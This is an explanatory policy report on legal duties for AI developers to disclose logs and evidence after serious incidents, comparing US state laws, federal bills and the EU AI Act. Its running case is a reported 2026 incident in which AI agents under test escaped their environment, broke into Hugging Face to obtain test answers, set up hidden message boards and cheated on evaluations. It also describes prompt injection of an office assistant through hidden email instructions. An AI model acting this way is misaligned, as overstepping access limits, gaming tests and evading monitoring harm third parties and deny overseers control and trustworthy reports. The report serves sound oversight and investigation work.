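# Conditional disclosure duties after serious harm from AI systems

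## What a conditional disclosure duty is and why it is proposed

A conditional disclosure duty is a legal duty to give investigators specified non-public evidence once a defined event has occurred, or once there is credible reason to suspect one. After a major air crash, for example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can travel to the site, read the flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff, even if the airline objects. For AI systems, the duty would fall on the developer that trained a model or the deployer that put it to use. The defined event would be serious harm or a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

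The idea drew much more attention in the summer of 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, with tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

### The four parts of the duty

A conditional disclosure duty must specify its trigger (the event, and the strength of evidence for it, that starts the duty), the evidence covered, the recipient, and the safeguards on how the recipient may use that evidence. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, illustrates most of these elements with an invented case. Before releasing a model, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which includes the claim that its safeguards will withstand attempts to trick them. An attacker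 then gets the model to help with a phishing campaign against staff at an electricity grid. Under Ortega's rule, any event that weakens a claim in the national security case counts as an incident, so this one triggers the duty. The developer telephones a government agency six hours after the discovery, within the proposed 24-hour limit, and the agency warns the grid. The agency does not ask for evidence until about three weeks later, when the danger is over. It then requests the inputs and outputs of the attacker's sessions, the model's written reasoning, and enough access to the model to work out which part of the attacker's prompt defeated the safeguards.

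The phone call that gives notice has to be quick and can include almost no detail. The request for evidence deliberately comes later, because evidence can be collected once somebody knows what to ask for, as long as it still exists.

Safeguards range from a confidentiality rule to tightly controlled access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing certain material to only part of an auditing team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Accident investigators could work under the same restrictions.

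The duty differs from related practices such as standing transparency, which is what a company discloses whether or not anything has gone wrong. Examples include published safety frameworks and model cards, which describe a model's training, intended uses and test results. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending this transparency to private reports. Details of training runs would go only to governments, while information about risks and near misses would also go to other participating developers and outside experts.

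The kind of audit Brundage and colleagues want would go deeper, because outside experts would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. But it would still start from those claims, whereas an investigation works backwards from something that went wrong.

An incident report is a short notice to an authority that an event happened. California, New York and Illinois have laws that require such reports, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) observes that they require little more than a date and a brief summary. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to investigate, but according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the result. (A code of practice asks for more from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.) An authority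 can therefore know that an incident happened and that the company investigated it without having seen any of the logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sets a much higher standard for serious incidents, under which the parties should be able to reconstruct what happened, identify the state the system was in, and support their findings with records that others can examine.

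### What an AI company holds

Most investigations would start with the activity log, the record of what went into and came out of an AI system and its tools. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a full log includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the user's requests, the web pages or emails the agent read, and the agent's answers and actions, all with timestamps. It also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, if the model produces one. The log of a single run of an agent is called a transcript.

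Ezell and colleagues use a real flaw to show why this matters. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices describe what happened but not why the model followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from its user's requests, or it may have recognised the difference and complied anyway. These faults probably need different repairs. To determine which occurred, an investigator would want the log, the chain of thought and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. Even then, the investigator could be wrong, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its answer.

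Other evidence concerns how the model came to behave as it does: the training data, the human ratings that shaped its answers, and the training records, including logs of what changed between versions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter people excessively. The company tentatively suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had caused the flattery in combination. An outsider without the training records could hardly have come up with that hypothesis, let alone tested it.

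Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, so weights are useful for reproducing a failure but dangerous to hand over.

Specialists classify access to an AI system and its records by depth. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds logs and deployment records, and white-box access adds weights, training data and training records. Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report include the exact model version, a redacted log and basic facts about the agent's tools. Companies would keep complete logs and training documents and provide them to investigators on request. Investigators would get grey-box or white-box access to the model itself only for incidents severe enough to justify it.

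### The July 2026 incident

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, gave the first public account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. An autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials, and the company did not know which model powered it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own. It had been testing how well they could hack, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

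One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. Another was an internal research model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) attributes most of the activity to it. According to that account, the agents obtained Hugging Face credentials on July 10, an internal alert prompted OpenAI to investigate on July 19, and the company linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, the day before it disclosed the incident publicly. OpenAI also brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

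### Why attach a condition

The two companies held different evidence. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, enough to rebuild the timeline and trace which credentials the intruder had touched, but it had no record of the intruder's reasoning. OpenAI had the chains of thought. In one that it later published, an agent wrote during the attack that this was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against the goal of solving its task. Hugging Face could not have found this by investigating its own servers.

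Arnold and Llerena list other questions that require the developer's evidence to answer: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the intrusion ran before anyone at OpenAI noticed, and whether there had been earlier signs. The answers heavily affect how worried we should be. We learn less about the future when agents escape a badly secured environment under strong pressure to succeed than when they escape a well-secured one with little prompting.

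Requiring developers to release such records all the time would expose sensitive information. Activity logs contain personal information about users, and training records contain trade secrets. The logs of a hacking agent contain working attacks and other people's passwords. Hugging Face analysed its records on its own machines and counted it a benefit that none of this material left them. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, accept that many safety details are "legitimately confidential".

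Disclosure could be made conditional on serious harm because these drawbacks are roughly constant, while the benefit is greater after a failure. A month of logs exposes about as many secrets whether or not something went wrong, but after a failure outsiders have a specific question to investigate. That question also narrows the request, perhaps to the transcripts of one evaluation over two weeks. Legislators cannot easily list in advance what should be disclosed. Arnold and Llerena expect that authorities will often not know which details they need until after a serious event, so they want authorities to have investigative powers. Their scheme would require light reports on many kinds of event and onerous disclosure for only a few. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), The Future Society, a nonprofit, has also recommended a statutory right of access to incident data.

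Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants to go further and require companies to publish the traces of what their agents did, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. The duty would still be conditional, but companies would disclose to the whole public, so somebody would first have to remove every usable attack and live password from the traces.

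Any condition has the weakness that somebody must know the event happened, and often only the developer does. Arnold and Llerena raise a version of this objection to the state reporting laws. Whether an event like July's counts under those laws can depend on whether the agents deceived their developer, and an authority may be unable to judge that without the evidence it is trying to get.

### The case for standing access

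For this reason, some people prefer standing access, which lets outsiders look inside the company before anything has gone wrong. The July chronology gives them a good argument. According to OpenAI's August account, in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The people who led the response to a related security problem on July 5 did not know what that activity signified, and testing resumed. A duty triggered by harm would have started no earlier than the break-in, about six weeks after the first signs. An outside inspector with access in June might have raised the alarm, but might also have missed the importance of the evidence, as OpenAI's own staff did.

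Ortega recounts that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island by stationing at least two of its staff at every nuclear plant. A purely conditional disclosure duty would only have helped the commission investigate the next accident better.

Brundage and colleagues propose something comparable for AI companies, with periodic deep assessments and continuous automated monitoring, because an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks. They rank audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level, which means more access than now and less reliance on the company's word. Standing access deep enough to replace an investigation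 is therefore not yet available, and their own design includes special reviews after serious incidents. People still disagree about whether a conditional duty is enough by itself. On the evidence of late May it is not, at least if the trigger is actual harm. A trigger that included serious warning signs would have worked better, if anyone had recognised them as such.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

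Others think that requiring disclosure is unnecessary and possibly harmful. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school, thinks policy should aim above all at rapid disclosure and joint repair. In his view, the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because they fear that a report will automatically bring punishment or a shutdown.

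The events of July support this. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, worked with Hugging Face on the investigation, and had outside researchers involved by July 29. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws clearly required it to report anything. An agency with subpoena power would probably have taken longer to make the same progress. The White House seems to have leaned the same way. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the final version of the White House framework for the most powerful models, which officials showed to companies in early August, had no process for public incident reporting.

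OpenAI disclosed the July incident quickly, but Hugging Face had already announced the breach, hired forensic specialists and gone to law enforcement, so staying silent would have been risky. OpenAI made no prompt announcement when its agents turned a German wiki into another message board, where they shared tips for cheating on evaluations. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* explains that OpenAI treated the episode as a research finding about unexpected model behaviour, which it usually reports in papers and system cards. When the episode was in the news in September 2026, OpenAI argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents (Fortune, 2026). It also conceded that its own practices "need to expand", in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Disclosure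 was slower when OpenAI alone decided how to classify the event than when an injured company had already gone public.

Companies also have a reason not to disclose voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena note that those that offer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. In a later piece, which Common Dreams quotes, they add that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the July incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

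Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares the situation to product recalls. Companies sometimes find defects that neither customers nor regulators can see, so a working system needs incentives to disclose and credible consequences for firms that fail to act. This goes beyond a purely voluntary scheme. Laseter fears automatic punishment, but a duty to open the logs need not include any. The NTSB, for example, can demand an airline's records but cannot regulate airlines. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, issues new safety rules.

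Even when investigation is separated from punishment, a company still has reason to hide evidence, because it may end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper. The company can also look less hard for problems, since it cannot disclose behaviour it never detected. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in reporting rules that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, because without minimum requirements for the assessment, the easiest way to comply is to do a poor one or none at all.

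## Defining the events that trigger the duty

Most triggers that legislators have written so far require companies only to report the incident, a much lighter duty than opening logs or models. They are still a useful guide because drafting a trigger for access to evidence involves the same choices: which events count, how much harm they must cause, how closely they must be linked to the AI system, how strong the evidence must be, who decides, and how soon the company must act.

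### The parts of a trigger

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Its text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
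- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The amount of harm required varies widely. One injury is enough if it results from a theft of weights or a loss of control. But a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, a fall in share prices does not count towards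 the $1 billion.

Laws also differ in how closely the system must be linked to the harm. SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model contributed materially. The EU AI Act (2024) is looser and counts an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to the harm. The difference matters most when the harm comes through a person's actions, such as when a user acts on a chatbot's advice.

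A disclosure rule has to set the required strength of evidence and the deadline together, because the deadline must run from something the developer knows. California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident, while New York gives it 72 hours. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the state's RAISE Act, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The reasonable-belief wording prevents a company that already has logs pointing clearly to an incident from delaying its conclusion, but it does not require the company to collect those logs.

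Under all these laws, the developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. In California, members of the public can also send reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review the developers' reports, but it may ignore those from the public.

Finally, the duty in SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a capable model trained with less computation falls outside it, regardless of what it does. The law requires a yearly review of this threshold, but not of the definition of an incident.

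### How the laws and bills compare

California and New York both came close to a trigger that did not depend on injury. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, amendments added the words "death or bodily injury" to the Californian provisions on model weights and loss of control. A California State Senate press release still gives "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident, without mentioning injury. The National Law Review explains that New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk" of critical harm. The examples in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* include unauthorised access to weights and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes how lawmakers then amended the act to follow California more closely. The Illinois General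 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also copies the Californian definition.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses almost the same list but removes the injury requirement from two entries, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, as would any loss of control. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran introduced in the same chamber, covers behaviour, such as attempts to deceive evaluators or to get unauthorised access to systems. It also covers capabilities, so a test result showing that a model could greatly help hackers might be reportable before anything had gone wrong.

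The EU AI Act creates two reporting duties that share one definition of a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines it as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report these incidents. Article 55 requires the same of companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, but sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable events.

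| Law or bill | Events that count | Deadline for the first report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes injury or death; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
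| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER bill | Any unauthorised access to weights; any loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception as in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Not enacted |
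| Moran bill | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights, or a credible attempt; dangerous capabilities; near misses averted by luck | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; faster for imminent or ongoing risks | Not enacted |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The harms in Article 3(49), for high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules |
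| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including copying of weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |

Illinois is the most recent of the three states to pass its law. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Hugging Face announced its breach ten days later.

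The two federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and members of the Congress elected in November would then have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. More generally, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. FRONTIER has sponsors from both parties, which should help. If it passed as introduced, it would override the states' reporting rules and replace their triggers with its broader one.

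### Three events under each definition

The table shows how the definitions differ when applied to three actual events: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the death of one person after long conversations with a chatbot, and the theft of a model's weights when nobody has yet been hurt.

| | July 2026 break-in | One death linked to a chatbot | Stolen weights, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Probably not | No | No |
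| FRONTIER bill | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moran bill | Probably | No | Yes |
| EU, Article 73 | No | Only if the system is high-risk | No |
| EU, Article 55 and Code | Arguable | Yes | Yes |

When the July break-in happened, California's was the only one of the three state laws in force. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only as deception. Arnold and Llerena find each requirement for deception uncertain. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which may be deception, but they may also have used every available means without hiding anything. The exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking in a controlled environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet is materially increased catastrophic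 risk. Most improvements in capability raise that risk somewhat, and this incident came nowhere close to causing mass injury. The agent's written remark that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" is limited evidence of deception, because an agent can know that an action may break a rule without concealing it from the developer.

The answer is much simpler under FRONTIER, because agents that leave their test environment and attack a stranger's servers are out of control on any ordinary reading, although the bill does not define loss of control. It is less clear when the 72 hours would have started. By OpenAI's account, the company connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, so a report would have been due on July 23, two days after its public statement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against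 OpenAI in November 2026, states instead that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. One OpenAI team had also seen agents reaching the internet against the rules in late May. The bill does not specify whether that would already be a loss of control, or whether a team's knowledge counts as the company's. If the answer to both is yes, the report would have been due around the start of June.

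The Moran bill covers attempts to circumvent safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems, so the attack probably fits if the Secretary of Commerce had designated the models as covered. The bill has an exception for behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but to use it, OpenAI would have to show, among other things, that the behaviour did not indicate what the models would do in deployment.

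In Europe, Article 73 does not apply because these were not high-risk systems. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit, but the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, such as the internal model behind most of the activity. A company could therefore dispute whether the most important part of the incident was covered.

**One death linked to a chatbot** would not meet any of the state definitions or FRONTIER's. It is far below the threshold of 50, and a chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself has not escaped its developer's control in the usual sense. The Moran bill is aimed at national security and large-scale threats to public safety, though the Secretary of Commerce could add other events by regulation. In Europe a death is a serious incident, and a signatory to the Code must report it within ten days if the signatory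 establishes or reasonably suspects that its model led to the death. The low standard of proof is important because the only evidence of how much the chatbot contributed would be the conversation logs, which the company holds. Article 73 would also apply if the chatbot were part of a high-risk system, but most general chatbots are not.

In California, New York and Illinois, stealing a frontier model is not reportable until somebody gets hurt. Suppose a thief copies the weights in March and a buyer uses them to injure someone in October. The developer would have no duty to report until October, and then only if it had traced the injury to the theft. By then, most of the server logs that could identify the thief might be gone. FRONTIER would require a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that someone had gained access, even if they had taken nothing. The Moran bill would extend to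 attempted thefts with a credible prospect of success. The Code covers the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, but Article 73 does not cover theft as such.

### Triggers that presuppose the answer

The July incident is hard to classify under the state laws because their definitions depend on facts that somebody would have to investigate first. Establishing that an agent deceived its developer requires reading the transcripts and deciding what the agent was trying to do. Establishing that the incident demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk requires knowing how well the test environment was secured and how strongly the instructions pushed the agent towards breaking out. Arnold and Llerena write that "the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information", and the law should not require it before anyone reports an incident.

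This is convincing for deception and catastrophic risk, though less so for the other events. A developer can often tell from servers and access records whether somebody copied the weights, without any theory of what its model intended. The states could therefore have made theft trigger the duty without requiring harm, and avoided the problem. FRONTIER's "loss of control" falls somewhere in between. Arnold and Llerena consider the term hard to define, and think that applying it requires knowing how difficult the incident was to stop. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and stops when told to is a much weaker example than one that keeps going for two days. A list of observable events, such as an agent reaching a network or an account that its operator had put off limits, would be easier to apply than either term.

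They would still treat deception or loss of control as sufficient grounds for a report, but would no longer require either. They would instead base reporting on whether an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. They suggest events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that demonstrate a failure of safety or security. The July incident qualifies on the last ground, which doesn't require anyone to establish what an agent intended.

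"Unexpected" is vague, and what is surprising in 2026 may be routine a year later. They accept this and want an agency to be able to revise the list, partly so that it can drop kinds of events that everyone has come to understand. The Moran bill would let the Secretary of Commerce add new reportable events. FRONTIER would let an official add to the contents of a report, but not to the definition of an incident. That official could also raise the computing threshold for covered models but not lower it.

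### Heavier duties for stronger evidence

The case for a low threshold depends on reports being easy to file, so Arnold and Llerena would reserve the narrow definitions in today's laws for more onerous disclosures. They would require fast reports for only a small subset of severe incidents. If a full account would interfere with the repair, a brief notice could come first and the details could follow once the event was over.

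The same reasoning applies to evidence, with more levels of disclosure. A developer that reasonably believes an agent has entered a system without permission, or that someone has gained access to its weights, would send a notice and keep the relevant records. If the notice left an important question open, the authority could ask for the logs of that event. Access to weights or training records would require a stronger trigger, such as serious harm or logs showing behaviour that the developer could not explain. In the July incident, an agent reaching the internet would have been enough to require a notice, and the attack on another company would have been enough to require the transcripts. Investigators would have had to give a reason for wanting the internal research model itself, such as needing to rerun the test with different instructions to find out what caused the behaviour.

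The condition for each level of disclosure should be something that the evidence from the level below can establish, or that outsiders can observe, such as an injury or a break-in. If the authority could read transcripts only after proving that an agent had deceived its developer, it would need those transcripts to prove the deception.

As the duty gets heavier, the developer must also have less say over whether it has been triggered. A developer can reasonably decide whether to send a one-page notice, at least if victims and employees can send one too. Letting it decide whether investigators may read its logs is much less acceptable, because it would be judging whether there was a case against itself. An authority could make that decision, with a right for the developer to challenge it.

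Ortega's rule, which counts any event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case, is another way to define the first level. It is useful because the developer has already written down what is not supposed to happen. If the case includes a claim that agents under test cannot reach the open internet, then the first time an agent reaches it is an incident, whatever the agent's motives, and OpenAI's observations in late May would have been enough. Investigators can start with the evidence the developer relied on to make the claim. A theft of weights would also count if the case included a claim about security. A single death linked to a chatbot probably would not, because a national security case has little reason to include claims about the safety of individual users.

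The weakness is that companies write the claims. If a developer promises "appropriate measures" to contain its agents, almost no event could contradict that promise. The scheme would need a regulator to specify which claims a case must contain and how precise they must be. FRONTIER would partly provide for this by requiring minimum standards for the safety frameworks that large developers publish. It does not link those frameworks to its definition of an incident, but a legislature could.

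### Late triggers, too many reports and the incentive not to look

The objection that a trigger based on harm comes too late is a good argument against the state definitions but a weaker one against conditional duties in general, because a legislature can define events that occur before anyone is hurt, such as the theft of a model or the escape of an agent. The Moran bill goes further and would require reports of near misses, where serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it. For example, a user might get dangerous help from a model but lack the skill to use it. Staff would still have to notice such events, but recognising that an agent has reached a forbidden network is easier than recognising that it poses a catastrophic risk.

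Broad triggers raise the opposite worry, that the authority will receive more reports than it can read. The complaint in California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the case concerns a problem faced by "every major AI lab". If five companies each had 80 such incidents, an agency would receive 400 short notices. A small staff could read these but could not properly investigate 400 sets of transcripts, so the broad trigger should apply only to the notices.

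The Moran bill's wording could produce far more than 400. It covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to deceive evaluators or circumvent safeguards, and Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by the research group METR that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt were a separate incident, a developer might have thousands to report in a week, and the few serious ones would be hard to find. The exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour would not exclude all of these attempts, since many tests that models cheat on are ordinary tests of skill. Periodic reports would handle common events better. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies aggregate and anonymise some reports. A developer could, for example, give monthly totals for ordinary cheating and report individually any attempt that reached a system outside the test. Aggregation would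 lose detail, but the developer would still have the logs if the totals looked strange.

A harder problem is that developers have an incentive not to look for incidents. Every US deadline in the table depends on what the developer has discovered, knows or reasonably believes, and the European ones start when the company becomes aware. A company that monitors its agents closely will therefore have more to report than a careless competitor with the same problems. Fines can make this worse. Under FRONTIER, a developer could owe up to $1 million for each day it failed to report an incident that it had reason to believe had occurred, but a developer that never collected the evidence would owe nothing under that provision.

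A company has less reason to avoid finding something if its first duty is only to send a one-page notice. The Moran bill would also stop the government from using a report to regulate the company that sent it or to bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Neither measure helps much if the company expects the notice to lead to a demand for its logs. The minimum requirements that Arnold and Llerena want for risk assessments should therefore extend to monitoring. If the law requires a developer to record what its agents do on the network and to review the alerts, turning off the monitoring is itself a violation.

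A legislature could also count the disclosure deadline from when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have known of the event. That would remove most of the benefit of ignorance, but it would lead to disputes in hindsight over whether a developer should have recognized signs like those of late May. Without an agreed standard of monitoring, a company could not know in advance what it was supposed to notice. An independent source of reports would help under either rule, since a developer gains less from failing to monitor when someone else may report the event first. Hugging Face was such a source in July, but a theft of weights, or an escape that damages only the developer's own systems, may have no outside victim to report it.

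## Preserving the evidence before it disappears

It can take years to settle who may see AI evidence that can disappear in seconds. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and first received a sample of ChatGPT conversations two years later, under a court order. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. A preservation duty, which requires a company to keep evidence unaltered, therefore has to start before the right to inspect that evidence is settled, and on weaker grounds than inspection would require.

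It is reasonable to require weaker grounds for preserving records than for disclosing them, because the company can later delete records that investigators turn out to have no right to, but nobody can get them back if the company deletes them first. Preservation still has drawbacks, since stored data can leak and people who deleted their chats presumably wanted them gone.

### The order in which evidence disappears

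People who investigate ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first, so they copy a machine's memory before its disks. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems.

| Evidence | How it disappears | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the AI chips, with the model's calculations in progress | The next request overwrites it | Install recording tools beforehand; recovery is mostly impractical today |
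| Context window: the full text given to the model, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | It goes when the request ends | Log the complete text as the model receives it |
| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | They pass once | Capture traffic continuously |
| Working memory of the software that runs the agent | It goes when the program stops | Copy the memory before shutting down |
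| Logs of requests and responses | The company deletes them on schedule, or never made them | Turn logging on, and suspend deletion after an incident |
| Retrieval store: the documents a system searches for answers | People add, remove and re-index documents | Take a dated snapshot |
| Records of an agent's actions, and its stored memory | The software may not record actions, and the memory keeps changing | Record each action and take a snapshot of the memory |
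| Model weights and checkpoints (saved versions of the model) | The developer replaces or retires a version | Keep a copy of the exact version |
| Training data and training records | They change slowly | Keep the data and a history of changes |

An order to preserve evidence comes too late for most of the evidence in the first four rows. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and obeys them, and the attacker then edits the page. The context window may be the only proof of what the agent read, and unless the company was already logging it, there is nothing to preserve. A legislature that wants this evidence must require companies to log it before any harm occurs.

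The software's working memory is a partial exception, because a quick response can save it. Staff who discover an agent attacking someone will want to shut it down, but doing so destroys that memory. If the agent runs on a virtual machine, they can often cut its network connection, pause the machine and copy its state instead. They should not let an attack continue in order to collect better evidence.

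Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how fast it decays, not by how useful it is, and they have not tested their order on a set of real investigations. They observe that the evidence best able to explain an incident often stays with the developer, where the victim cannot get it. A victim can record its own network traffic but depends on the developer to keep the model and its training records. Even the evidence in the last row is not entirely safe. Authors suing OpenAI in the same litigation as the Times plan to seek penalties over its alleged destruction of data related to books.

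### Keeping the exact version

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the problem of versions with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator saves the transcripts and the version name the system reported, but the provider has since updated the model. If the regulator reruns the same prompts and gets harmless answers, it cannot tell whether the update fixed the fault or the fault lay elsewhere, for example in a document the assistant had retrieved.

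Such updates can happen without customers being told. They can also be justified. OpenAI withdrew its excessively flattering GPT-4o update within days, which was good for users, but outsiders could no longer test that version through ChatGPT.

As a remedy, the paper proposes "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. No standard method for this exists yet, but a company can still keep much of the necessary information. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact model version and settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. For each new version, developers would also log changes to the training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools).

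A perfect copy of a model may still behave differently on a second run, because models generate text partly at random and the documents and tools they use change. One harmless rerun therefore proves little. Investigators would do better to repeat the test many times and measure how often the failure recurs.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the evidence since the company saved it. The usual method is a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if the file does. A chain of custody also records who held the evidence, when they held it and what they did with it. But a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed. A company could remove the embarrassing transcripts, hash the rest and hand over files that still match their hashes. Hashing log entries as the system writes them and immediately depositing the hashes with an outside body would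 make this harder, and the outside body would learn almost nothing about the contents.

Under Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the incident's cause. This only requires the provider to tell them, so an authority might learn about a change and still have no copy of the original system. A developer can usually save a copy of the faulty version and then fix the live one, so a legislature could require that copy.

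### How long companies keep logs

OpenAI set out its retention periods in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). When a consumer deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from the account immediately and erases it from its systems within 30 days. For its API, which businesses use to build on its models, OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. Both rules have exceptions for legal obligations. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic also kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies.

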